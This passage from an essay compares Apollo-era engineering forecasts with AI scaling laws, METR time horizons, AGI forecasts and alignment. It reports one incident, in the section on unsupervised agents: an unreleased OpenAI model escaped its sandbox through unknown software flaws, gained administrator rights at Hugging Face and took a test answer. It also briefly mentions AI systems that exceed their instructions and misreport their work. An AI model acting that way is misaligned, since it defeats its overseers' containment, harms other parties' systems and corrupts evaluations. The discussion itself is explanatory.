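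The engines were further behind, but they already had specifications and dates. The F-1, which burned kerosene, was to produce 1.5 million pounds of thrust, as much as the eight first-stage engines of NASA's early Saturn rocket combined. Its builders had already fired the thrust chamber on a test stand, and Low's group expected a fully qualified engine by the end of 1965. A smaller hydrogen engine, the J-2, was also in development. Five F-1s would eventually lift the Saturn V with a hundred times the thrust of the Redstone rocket that carried Alan Shepard.

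With these figures, the group could calculate what a Moon landing would require, though nobody had flown one. In 1961 the United States could send about 750 pounds to the Moon. A planned rocket called the Saturn C-2 would raise that to more than 15,000 pounds by 1967, which was still too little for a landing. But with six or seven C-2 launches, NASA could assemble and fuel a vehicle in Earth orbit that would land an 8,000-pound spacecraft and bring it back. A much larger rocket, the Nova, might do it in one launch. In May 1961, after only a few weeks of work, another NASA group under William Fleming calculated that a direct flight would need a landing stage of 43,000 kilograms, 85% of it fuel, according to *Chariots for Apollo*.

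Low had been pressing for a Moon landing since 1959, so his group was not neutral about whether one was possible. But people with other interests had come to much the same view. In 1958 the Air Force proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion. A year later the Army proposed a lunar outpost for twelve men by late 1966, for $6 billion. Both wanted the work, and Logsdon finds their figures remarkably naive. The best check comes from a White House committee under the chemist Donald Hornig, which was skeptical about sending people into space at all. In December 1960 it estimated that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for the flights leading up to it. The Air Force's and the committee's estimates differ by a factor of at least twenty, but both groups thought engineers could build what a landing required.

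Low's group expected a landing between 1968 and 1971, at a total cost of about $7 billion. The date was right, but the cost was more than three times as high, and NASA might well have missed the date on the budget Low had in mind. Still, the group made its forecast before anyone had designed the rocket, and it is hard to see how it could have done so if the plan had depended on a discovery. Communications of the ACM makes the general point that nobody can draw up a schedule that depends on fundamental breakthroughs.

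### What NASA did not know

Apollo was still much less settled than "known plan" suggests. When Kennedy spoke, NASA had not chosen a rocket or a route. It could fly straight to the lunar surface in one enormous rocket, or launch several smaller ones and join their loads in Earth orbit. *Contending Modes*, a chapter from a history of the Apollo spacecraft, reports that a February 1960 study by von Braun's group judged these the only two feasible methods, but NASA eventually chose a third.

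In that method, lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main spacecraft stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander goes down and comes back up to meet it. Landing and returning to orbit takes a total speed change of about 4 km/s, so by the rocket equation, with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, every ton that makes the round trip needs nearly 3 tons of propellant. Only about 2% of a Moon rocket's launch weight gets as far as the path to the Moon, so leaving one ton in lunar orbit reduces the launch weight by well over 100 tons. But the two spacecraft have to find each other a quarter of a million miles from help, and in 1961 no two spacecraft had ever met.

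John Houbolt, a Langley engineer, argued for the method so persistently that he bypassed several layers of management, and NASA's first reaction was to discipline him. By June 1962 von Braun had come to support it, which surprised many of his own staff. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still opposed it. Logsdon's essay in *Project Apollo* describes Wiesner arguing about it with von Braun and NASA's head, James Webb, in September, within earshot of reporters, until the president stepped in. NASA made the choice final on 7 November 1962, nearly eighteen months after Kennedy's speech and after more than a million hours of study. Even then, Webb told Kennedy that the matter "cannot be conclusively proved before the fact".

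This was a serious disagreement among very able people, and a wrong choice could have made NASA miss the deadline. But a member of the British Interplanetary Society had already described lunar-orbit rendezvous in a 1948 paper, so nobody had to discover it. All sides used the same equation to compare weights, and they disagreed about how to trade weight against risk and time.

The choice of hydrogen fuel is better evidence that Apollo did not rely only on existing technology. In December 1959 NASA decided to use hydrogen in all the upper stages of the Saturn as soon as it could, and by May 1961 no hydrogen-fueled rocket had flown. Chemists knew how much energy hydrogen would release, so they could predict its high exhaust speed, but NASA was betting that engineers could learn to store and pump a liquid at about 250 degrees below zero Celsius. Logsdon doubts that experts would have told Kennedy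 a landing was possible by 1967 without the decision to use hydrogen. That decision was an exception to the technological conservatism that Communications of the ACM attributes to NASA, which in much of the program did choose the better-proven of two workable methods even if it cost more.

Kennedy's *Address at Rice University* (1962) describes a giant rocket made of new metal alloys, "some of which have not yet been invented", which seems to contradict Low's report. The phrase was partly rhetoric, since the Saturn V's builders made its main propellant tanks from aluminum alloys that dated from the 1950s or earlier. Where engineers did need a better metal, they could state the heat and stress it had to withstand, and metallurgists could search for it routinely by varying the mixture and heat treatment and testing the results. If the search had failed, the designers could have used a heavier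 part and more fuel.

Design work alone could not settle some questions, such as how the body would cope with days of weightlessness, how much radiation a crew would meet and what the Moon's surface was like. Low's group planned to find out with animals, satellites and robotic probes before fixing the design. If weightlessness proved harmful, the spacecraft would need some form of artificial gravity, and if the radiation was strong, it would need shielding. Either would add weight, and the group could work out how many extra launches a given weight would take. It allowed for a spacecraft of up to 16,000 pounds, twice its basic figure. A bad enough result could have ended the plan, but the planners knew what to measure and roughly how each result would affect the weight and the number of launches.

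In 1961 NASA knew which principles any design had to obey, but it did not know which design would work and lacked some of the facts it needed to choose one. Pettit's calculation illustrates a different situation, in which engineers don't know of any principle that would work. He applied the rocket equation to a larger Earth with stronger gravity and found that if the planet were about 50% larger, a hydrogen rocket at the practical limit of 96% propellant could not escape it. Engineers there with the same equation, the same engines and the same $24 billion would have needed a new way of leaving the ground.

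## Whether AI's scaling laws work like the rocket equation

Scaling laws are the closest thing AI developers have to the rocket equation, and the best-known one applies to language models. Companies use these formulas before a large training run because, like NASA with a Moon rocket, they can't afford to build several full-sized versions and see which works.

### The formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

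N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. L is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, and L is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-seven chance would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

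E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know whether "she opened the" will continue with "door" or "letter". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. A and B scale these two terms, while the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. To find the five constants, researchers train many small models, measure their losses and look for the values that fit best. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

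### How the formula changed between 2020 and 2024

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the first widely used formulas of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times as much computing power to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers accordingly built very large models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion, and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

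That advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was. Hoffmann's team believed this helped lead Kaplan's team to conclude that size should grow faster than data. Hoffmann's team predicted that Gopher's computing budget would be better used on a model a quarter of the size with more than four times the data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, scoring more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

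The constants in DeepMind's published Chinchilla formula were also inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, 2024) tested the formula without DeepMind's data, using 240 data points recovered from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. The formula fitted those points badly because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and rounding had made the error worse. The stated margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected formula recommends about 20, which matches DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed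 the practical advice.

### A worked example

With the 2024 constants, the formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰ and D is 1.4 × 10¹². The size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so the predicted loss is 1.974. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data would divide those terms by 2.23 and 2.32, lowering the predicted loss to 1.886.

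This larger model needs a hundred times the computing power, and its loss is only a little over 4% lower. The percentage is small because most of the loss is the floor, E, which no model can get below. The avoidable part falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069.

The same calculation with DeepMind's own constants (before rounding) gives different answers:

| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
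|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.806 | 1.886 |

The 2022 and 2024 constants come from the same experiments. The larger model reaches a loss of 1.806 with the 2022 constants, but the 2024 constants imply that loss cannot fall below 1.817 for a model of any size.

### A fit without a derivation

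The rocket equation follows from Newton's laws, so its form is not in doubt, though an engineer may measure an exhaust speed wrongly. The scaling law has no such theoretical basis. Kaplan's team noted that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and on how they split text into tokens, and so have no "fundamental meaning".

Theorists have tried to explain why the loss falls so smoothly. One idea is that knowledge comes in separate pieces, a few needed constantly and most only rarely, and that a bigger network learns more of the rare ones. If how often the pieces are needed follows a power law, the loss will too. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) proposes redundancy in the data as the cause. Even if these explanations are right, none of them lets a developer calculate the constants for a new model without first training smaller ones.

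The lack of a derivation matters most when a planner extrapolates. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those chosen by the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data, equally good fits gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. The form of the equation is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas. In one test far outside the fitted range, the Hoffmann formula's error was six times as large as the alternative's, though in another the two errors were nearly equal.

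Those factors look worse than they are, because the loss curve is so flat by this stage that a small difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in computing power. For the larger model in the worked example, an error of little more than 1% in the predicted loss is equivalent to a tenfold error in the computing budget. A company can still get a good rough estimate of its next model's loss. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It is harder to pick a distant loss and estimate the computing power needed to reach it, which a planner aiming at AGI would have to do.

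### From predicting text to doing work

The rocket equation gives delta-v, the change in velocity that a mission needs. A rocket that has enough delta-v and can steer will reach its destination. The scaling law gives a model's error in predicting text, but people buy models for other reasons.

Models with lower loss usually do better at most things, but their performance can improve very unevenly as loss falls. Suppose that a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 5% of such tasks. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A smooth improvement in per-step accuracy would look like a sudden new ability to someone who saw only the finished tasks.

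OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains a successful prediction of this harder kind. Its researchers forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, though they warned that other abilities remained hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) supports that warning. It reviewed published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases.

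Reinforcement learning has changed the problem again, because it rewards a model for succeeding at a task instead of lowering its loss on text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours to look for a scaling law for this stage. It found that a model's score on problems held back from training rises along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling, and that the early part of a 100,000 chip-hour run predicted the later part well. Such a formula is more useful to a planner than one that predicts loss, because it predicts success directly. But researchers have to fit the ceiling again for each training recipe. Each ceiling also applies to only one kind of problem with checkable answers, and a lab can't add up these ceilings to find out whether it will get an AGI.

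### The missing target

NASA knew that a rocket needed a delta-v of about 12.5 km/s to leave for the Moon, but nobody knows what loss an AGI would need, or whether any loss would be low enough. Brooks's airplane analogy is about this gap. When GPT-3 came out, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joked that the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters", which is 2 to the power of 42 (quoted by Levin and Maas). Several researchers have tried to make a serious estimate.

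#### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, uses biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over the 30 years (10⁹ seconds) a person takes to grow up and learn a profession. All the brains in the history of evolution may have done about 10⁴¹. Cotra also made several estimates of what it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, based on how much data existing networks needed. These fall between the other two figures.

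She gave each anchor a weight, then estimated how quickly chips would get cheaper, methods would improve and companies would increase their spending. The model then gave the probability that somebody could afford the training by a given year. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own forecast to about 2040.

The method is attractive because it gives people who disagree something specific to argue about. But its anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and an engineer that uncertain about the distance to the Moon could not have designed a rocket to get there. The brain may also be a poor guide to what a very different machine needs.

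Developers have already passed the lowest anchor, the total computation in a human upbringing. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twenty times that total, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. This is only weak evidence against the approach, because Cotra gave that anchor a weight of 5% and put most of her probability above 10³⁰ operations. The higher anchors are hard to check because she stated them for 2020 methods, and each improvement since then lowers the requirement by an amount nobody can measure exactly. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting models based on computing power now center on the 2030s.

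Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she discusses a different kind of forecast, in which AI speeds up AI research and the gains compound. She finds that naively extrapolating this implies superintelligence within a year.

#### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both later worked on the 2024 re-estimate, tried to derive a target from the scaling law. Their "Direct Approach" uses the avoidable part of the loss, L − E. In information theory, this is the average evidence that each token of human writing gives an ideal judge that a person, not the model, wrote it.

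Chinchilla's avoidable loss is 0.157 per token. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to be nine-to-one sure needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence, which takes about 14 tokens, or ten words. For the model ten times larger, it would take about 32 tokens. A forecaster can choose a longer text, such as a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens, and ask what model would keep the judge unsure to the end. Such a model could presumably write papers as well as scientists do, because the judge could otherwise use any difference in quality to identify it.

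That requires an avoidable loss of about 0.00022. With the 2024 constants, the formula gives a training run of about 6 × 10³⁹ operations. The 2022 constants give about 1.6 × 10⁴³, roughly 2,700 times as many. Neither run is feasible, and the gap between them shows how unreliable the formula is this far from the data.

Barnett and Besiroglu treated the requirement for fooling an ideal judge as an upper bound. Real readers are much easier to fool, and a machine can do useful work without imitating people perfectly, so they reduced the requirement by a factor they had to guess. The interactive model Epoch built on this approach estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2033.

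That date is still ahead, but the measure has become less useful. Leading companies rarely publish how many parameters their models have or how many tokens they were trained on, so outsiders can't calculate the loss. Reinforcement learning also moves a model away from imitating people. A system that writes correct proofs in a style no human would use is easy to distinguish from a mathematician, but that doesn't make it less capable.

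#### METR's time horizon

METR doesn't use the loss at all. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, they fitted a curve of roughly this form:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and k measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the agent's "50% time horizon". This horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do and has little to do with how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish much faster than people.

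The original estimate, in March 2025, was that the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend held, within five years AI would be doing many software tasks that take a person a month.

| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
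| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The last figure surprised even people who follow AI progress closely. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she expected it to pass 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Horizons were already hard to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

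METR released a revised test on 20 November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warn that measurement is getting harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

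### What horizon would be long enough

The time horizon is in units that anyone can understand, which makes it a much better candidate for AI's delta-v than the loss. It still needs a target. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the trend reaches various possible targets on these dates:

| Target, in hours of human work | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
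| 80 (two weeks) | September 2027 | January 2027 |
| 167 (a month) | May 2028 | May 2027 |
| 2,000 (a year) | June 2030 | August 2028 |
| 80,000 (a 40-year career) | July 2033 | May 2030 |

Cotra gives a reason the target might be near the top of the table. People can't easily split a one-hour debugging job among several programmers, but they routinely split a year-long project into pieces. If long projects consist of tasks that take a week or two, then agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks, with other agents to manage them, could keep going on a project of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, since people on a big project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Some work may also be impossible to split. Her example is a mathematician who struggles with a conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough. The right target therefore depends on whether AGI has to do that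 sort of work, which is much of what the two camps disagree about.

Errors in the measurement matter less than the choice of target. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large equals 1.2 doublings and would move each date in the table by five to eight months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises the more awkward problem that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart don't represent equal progress,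 and nobody yet knows how much progress a step represents beyond 16 hours.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task. If so, its horizon for 80% success would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its horizon for 99% success about one sixty-ninth. An agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR finds that the 80% horizon has grown at much the same rate as the 50% horizon, so a stricter standard would delay the dates without changing the trend.

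The bigger gap is between test tasks and jobs. METR chose tasks with clear instructions that a computer could mark, and its contractors knew no more about each project than a new hire would. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in areas outside software, such as self-driving and using a computer's screen and mouse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's figures with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 to 35 months of progress. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolations, which were made by other people and are not METR's own measurements. But *How good are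 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result. Epoch gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Engineers have always used fitted formulas

A defender of scaling laws can object that this holds AI to an unusual standard. Engineers built bridges, steam engines and sewers with formulas fitted to measurements, often long before anyone could derive them. Even the rocket equation needs an exhaust speed, which engineers check on a test stand.

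The scaling law closely resembles the lift formula that the Wright brothers used to design their gliders, because both had faulty constants that were later corrected. The constant in the lift formula was more than a century old, and other people had estimated it by experiment. When the brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they worked out from their own measurements that the constant should be about a third lower. They tested some 200 small wings in a wind tunnel and flew under power in 1903.

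So the objection answers the complaint that scaling laws lack a derivation, but not the other two complaints. The Wrights' formula predicted lift, the force that keeps an airplane up, and they knew how much lift they needed because they could weigh the machine and the pilot. An inaccurate constant in the formula delayed them by a season. If they had instead had a perfect formula for the smoothness of the airflow, but no idea how smooth it had to be, they could have kept improving the smoothness for years without knowing whether they were about to fly.

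An AI formula could become that useful if a lab first picked a target it could check, such as a system that does all of the lab's research. The lab could take a representative sample of its projects, have its staff judge the system's results as they would a colleague's, and record what share the system completed to that standard. It would then need a formula that predicted this share from things it could buy, such as computing power and data, and it would have to write down its predictions before training each new model. If a few predictions in a row were correct, each well outside the range of the earlier data, the lab's planners would be in roughly the position of Low's group at NASA in early 1961.

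The formula would also have to be able to show that an approach will fall short. The rocket equation ruled out a single-stage Moon rocket, so engineers knew they needed another design. If the lab's curve flattened out at 70% of its projects, the lab would know before spending more money on the same method that it would not help.

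## Apollo's unsolved problems and their counterparts in AI

NASA had the rocket equation when Kennedy spoke, but it still didn't know how to do a lot of things. Five of its open problems have rough counterparts in AI, some much closer than others.

Only one of these five comparisons has a published source. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has compared alignment (making AI systems act as intended) to aiming a rocket at the Moon. The other four comparisons are new, as is pairing alignment with the crew's return, and the only support for them is how well they fit.

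| Open in May 1961 | How and when it ended | Nearest AI problem | Match | AI problem in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which route to take | Analysis on paper, November 1962 | Which architecture and training method to use | Fair | Open |
| Combustion instability in the F-1 engine | About 2,000 full-scale firings, by 1965 | Unstable training runs | Good | Mostly solved |
| Rendezvous in orbit | Calculation and practice flights, December 1965 | Long unsupervised tasks and teams of agents | Fair | Partly solved |
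| Strength of the lunar surface | Robot landers, 1966 | What general intelligence requires | Poor | Open |
| Bringing the crew back | Ground tests and test flights, December 1968 | Alignment | Disputed | Open |

### The route and the training method

NASA compared three routes on paper before it settled on lunar-orbit rendezvous. AI developers have to choose an architecture (how a network's parts connect) and a training method, and they are still changing both.

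The biggest recent change in training was the move to models that reason in writing, called a chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), traces his confidence in these models to mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow produced the first results suggesting that this kind of training would scale. The underlying method, reinforcement learning, was decades old by then, and lunar-orbit rendezvous had likewise been in print since 1948. But OpenAI had to run an experiment to learn whether its training would scale, whereas NASA could calculate in advance what rendezvous would save.

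A leading lab was also still altering the transformer's basic design more than nine years after Google researchers published it. According to ZURB, a design company, GPT-6 Astra uses "opaque recurrence", in which the model loops through some of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out in readable steps. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) also mentions leaked architectural changes, which briefly made the situation look even more alarming than it was.

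That is only weak evidence that AI developers lack a plan, because a wrong choice sets them back less than it would have set back NASA. If NASA had picked the giant Nova rocket and regretted it in 1965, it would have missed the deadline. A lab that drops an architecture keeps its chips, its data and most of its software, so it can wait longer to choose an approach and can try several at once.

### Combustion instability and unstable training runs

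The burning gas in a rocket engine can start to pulse, a problem called combustion instability. If a pressure wave crossing the combustion chamber makes the propellant burn faster where the pressure is highest, each crossing strengthens the wave. The wave can wreck the engine within a fraction of a second. The F-1 was especially prone to this because its chamber was so big, and in June 1962 combustion instability destroyed an F-1 on a test stand in California.

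Nobody could calculate which designs would be stable, and engineers still can't fully predict combustion instability from theory. NASA and Rocketdyne, the engine's builder, set up a joint team to work on the injector, the metal plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the chamber. The team changed the size and angle of the holes and tried different arrangements of baffles to break up the waves. An unstable design might run smoothly in any one test, so the engineers set off small bombs inside the running engine and timed how long the pressure took to settle. After about 2,000 full-scale firings, they had an engine that recovered within about a tenth of a second. NASA qualified it for crewed flight in 1966, some months later than Low's group had expected. Thirteen Saturn Vs flew with 65 of these engines, and none failed in flight.

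A training run can go wrong in a similar way. Each update to the weights depends on the errors the network has just made, so a bad update can cause larger errors, which cause a worse update. The loss jumps, and sometimes never comes back down. The loss jumped about 20 times when Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. Each time, its engineers went back to a copy of the model saved shortly before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. This worked, but the skipped data alone apparently hadn't caused the jumps, since training an earlier saved copy on the same batches produced no jump.

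Developers have since found remedies for training instability, such as limiting the size of each update and rescaling the signals inside the network. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model without ever having to return to an earlier saved copy. Reinforcement learning has its own instabilities, and a new training method can reintroduce old ones, but instability no longer stops a well-funded lab from training a large model.

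Rocketdyne's engine instability is the closest match of the five, and it supports the view that AI development is executing a known plan. Rocketdyne didn't fully understand its engine, which weakens the argument that AI can't be an engineering project while nobody understands why neural networks work as well as they do. Rocketdyne did have the advantages that an unstable engine failed in an obvious way and that the team could trigger the failure whenever it liked.

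### Rendezvous and unsupervised agents

A pilot's instincts turned out to be a poor guide to meeting another spacecraft in orbit. In June 1965 James McDivitt tried to fly Gemini 4 up to the empty rocket stage that had just put it into orbit. He pointed the capsule at the stage and fired his thrusters, but the stage got further away.

A spacecraft that speeds up moves into a higher orbit, which takes longer to complete. An extra 1 m/s lengthens a 90-minute orbit by about two seconds. The spacecraft travels at nearly 8 km/s, so after one orbit it is about 16 km behind where it would otherwise have been.

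NASA's specialists knew this before McDivitt took off, so NASA needed to calculate each maneuver in advance and practice. On 15 December 1965 Gemini 6 flew to within about a foot of Gemini 7. Neil Armstrong docked Gemini 8 with an uncrewed target three months later, though a stuck thruster then sent the joined craft into a spin. NASA flew ten crewed Gemini missions in 20 months, largely to gain this kind of experience.

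The closest AI counterpart to rendezvous is getting agents to carry out long tasks without supervision, alone or in teams. In both cases, the parts exist and the difficulty is making them work together without help nearby. Agents already do a lot of work. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but that figure doesn't show how much of the work was good.

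The ability to work on long tasks may no longer be the main obstacle for AI models. 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a somewhat sensational Chinese report on Pachocki's essay, describes an attack that few human hackers could have carried out alone and that nobody at OpenAI wanted. While stuck on a test problem, an unreleased OpenAI model exploited previously unknown software flaws to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment where it was supposed to work. Over the next few dozen hours, it gained administrator rights on computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and took the answer from a database there.

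AI agents are improving through graded practice, as the Gemini crews did, and METR's lengthening time horizons record that improvement. The parallel is only moderately close, because NASA could calculate the right maneuver and compare the pilot's flying with it, while there is usually no right answer against which to check an agent's month of open-ended research.

### The Moon's surface and the requirements of intelligence

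In 1955 the astronomer Thomas Gold proposed that deep dust might cover the Moon's plains, and some engineers worried that a lander would sink into it. The Soviet probe Luna 9 landed in February 1966 without sinking. NASA's Surveyor 1 followed in June, and its feet sank about an inch. Its data implied the soil could bear about 5 pounds per square inch.

That was far more than Apollo needed. The designers had allowed for weak soil before anyone had touched it, giving the lunar lander four wide footpads with a total area of about 4,300 square inches. The lander weighed about 2,700 pounds in the Moon's gravity at touchdown, so it pressed on the ground with about 0.6 pounds per square inch, less than a person does standing on Earth.

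AI developers don't even know what to measure to find out what general intelligence requires, so their ignorance is much greater than that of Apollo's engineers. According to 华尔街见闻, Pachocki accepts that no satisfactory theory explains how intelligence generalizes, that is, how a system gets from its training examples to cases unlike them. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results often astonish the people running them.

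One landing more or less settled whether a spacecraft would sink into the Moon's surface. The closest equivalent for an AI lab is training a larger model, which shows what that model can do but not what is still missing. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model at its release as meaningfully approximating AGI, but the release did not settle how close AGI was.

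### Bringing the crew back

Kennedy's goal included the astronauts' safe return, which was a large part of the difficulty. In May 1961 the United States had brought back one man from space, at less than a third of orbital speed. A capsule returning from the Moon would reach the atmosphere at about 11 km/s, with twice the energy per kilogram of one returning from Earth orbit. Its entry angle also had to fall within a range about two degrees wide. At a steeper angle, the heat and deceleration would kill the crew, and at a shallower one, the capsule would skip back out into space.

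NASA's theorists had worked out this entry corridor by 1959, so engineers knew what the heat shield and the guidance system had to do. They tested shield materials on the ground. In November 1967 the uncrewed Apollo 4 capsule survived reentry at about 11 km/s, and in December 1968 the crew of Apollo 8 returned from lunar orbit.

Apollo's worst accident happened even though the relevant science was understood. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a ground test when fire swept through their capsule, which had poor wiring, a pure oxygen atmosphere and a hatch they could not open in time. It was already well known that things burn fiercely in pure oxygen. Gene Kranz, a flight director, told his team that they had been too keen on the schedule to stop, and NASA did not fly astronauts again for 20 months.

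The usual definitions of AGI don't require it to be aligned, so a company could build one without solving alignment, just as NASA could have reached the Moon sooner if Kennedy had asked only for a one-way trip. In practice, building AGI and aligning it are hard to separate, because nobody can leave a system to work unsupervised if it exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done.

### The argument that alignment lacks its basic theory

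In 2018 MIRI published "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is set in a world where people have airplanes and crude rockets but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, talks with Alfonso, a skeptic who can't see what the institute is for.

Beth worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, and that nobody knows where to point it instead. Alfonso thinks engineers can aim ahead of the Moon, add fins and steer back whenever the rocket drifts off course. Beth suspects that the fins will stop working once the rocket is high enough. She is right, because fins need air. The fins stand for the corrections that developers make to today's AI systems, which might stop working on much more capable ones.

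The institute is trying to find the speed and angle at which a ball fired from an imaginary cannon would circle the Earth forever. Newton used the same imaginary cannonball to explain orbits. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon. Beth replies that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. MIRI's equivalent was to study simplified agents, including how an agent could build a successor and be sure it would keep the same goals.

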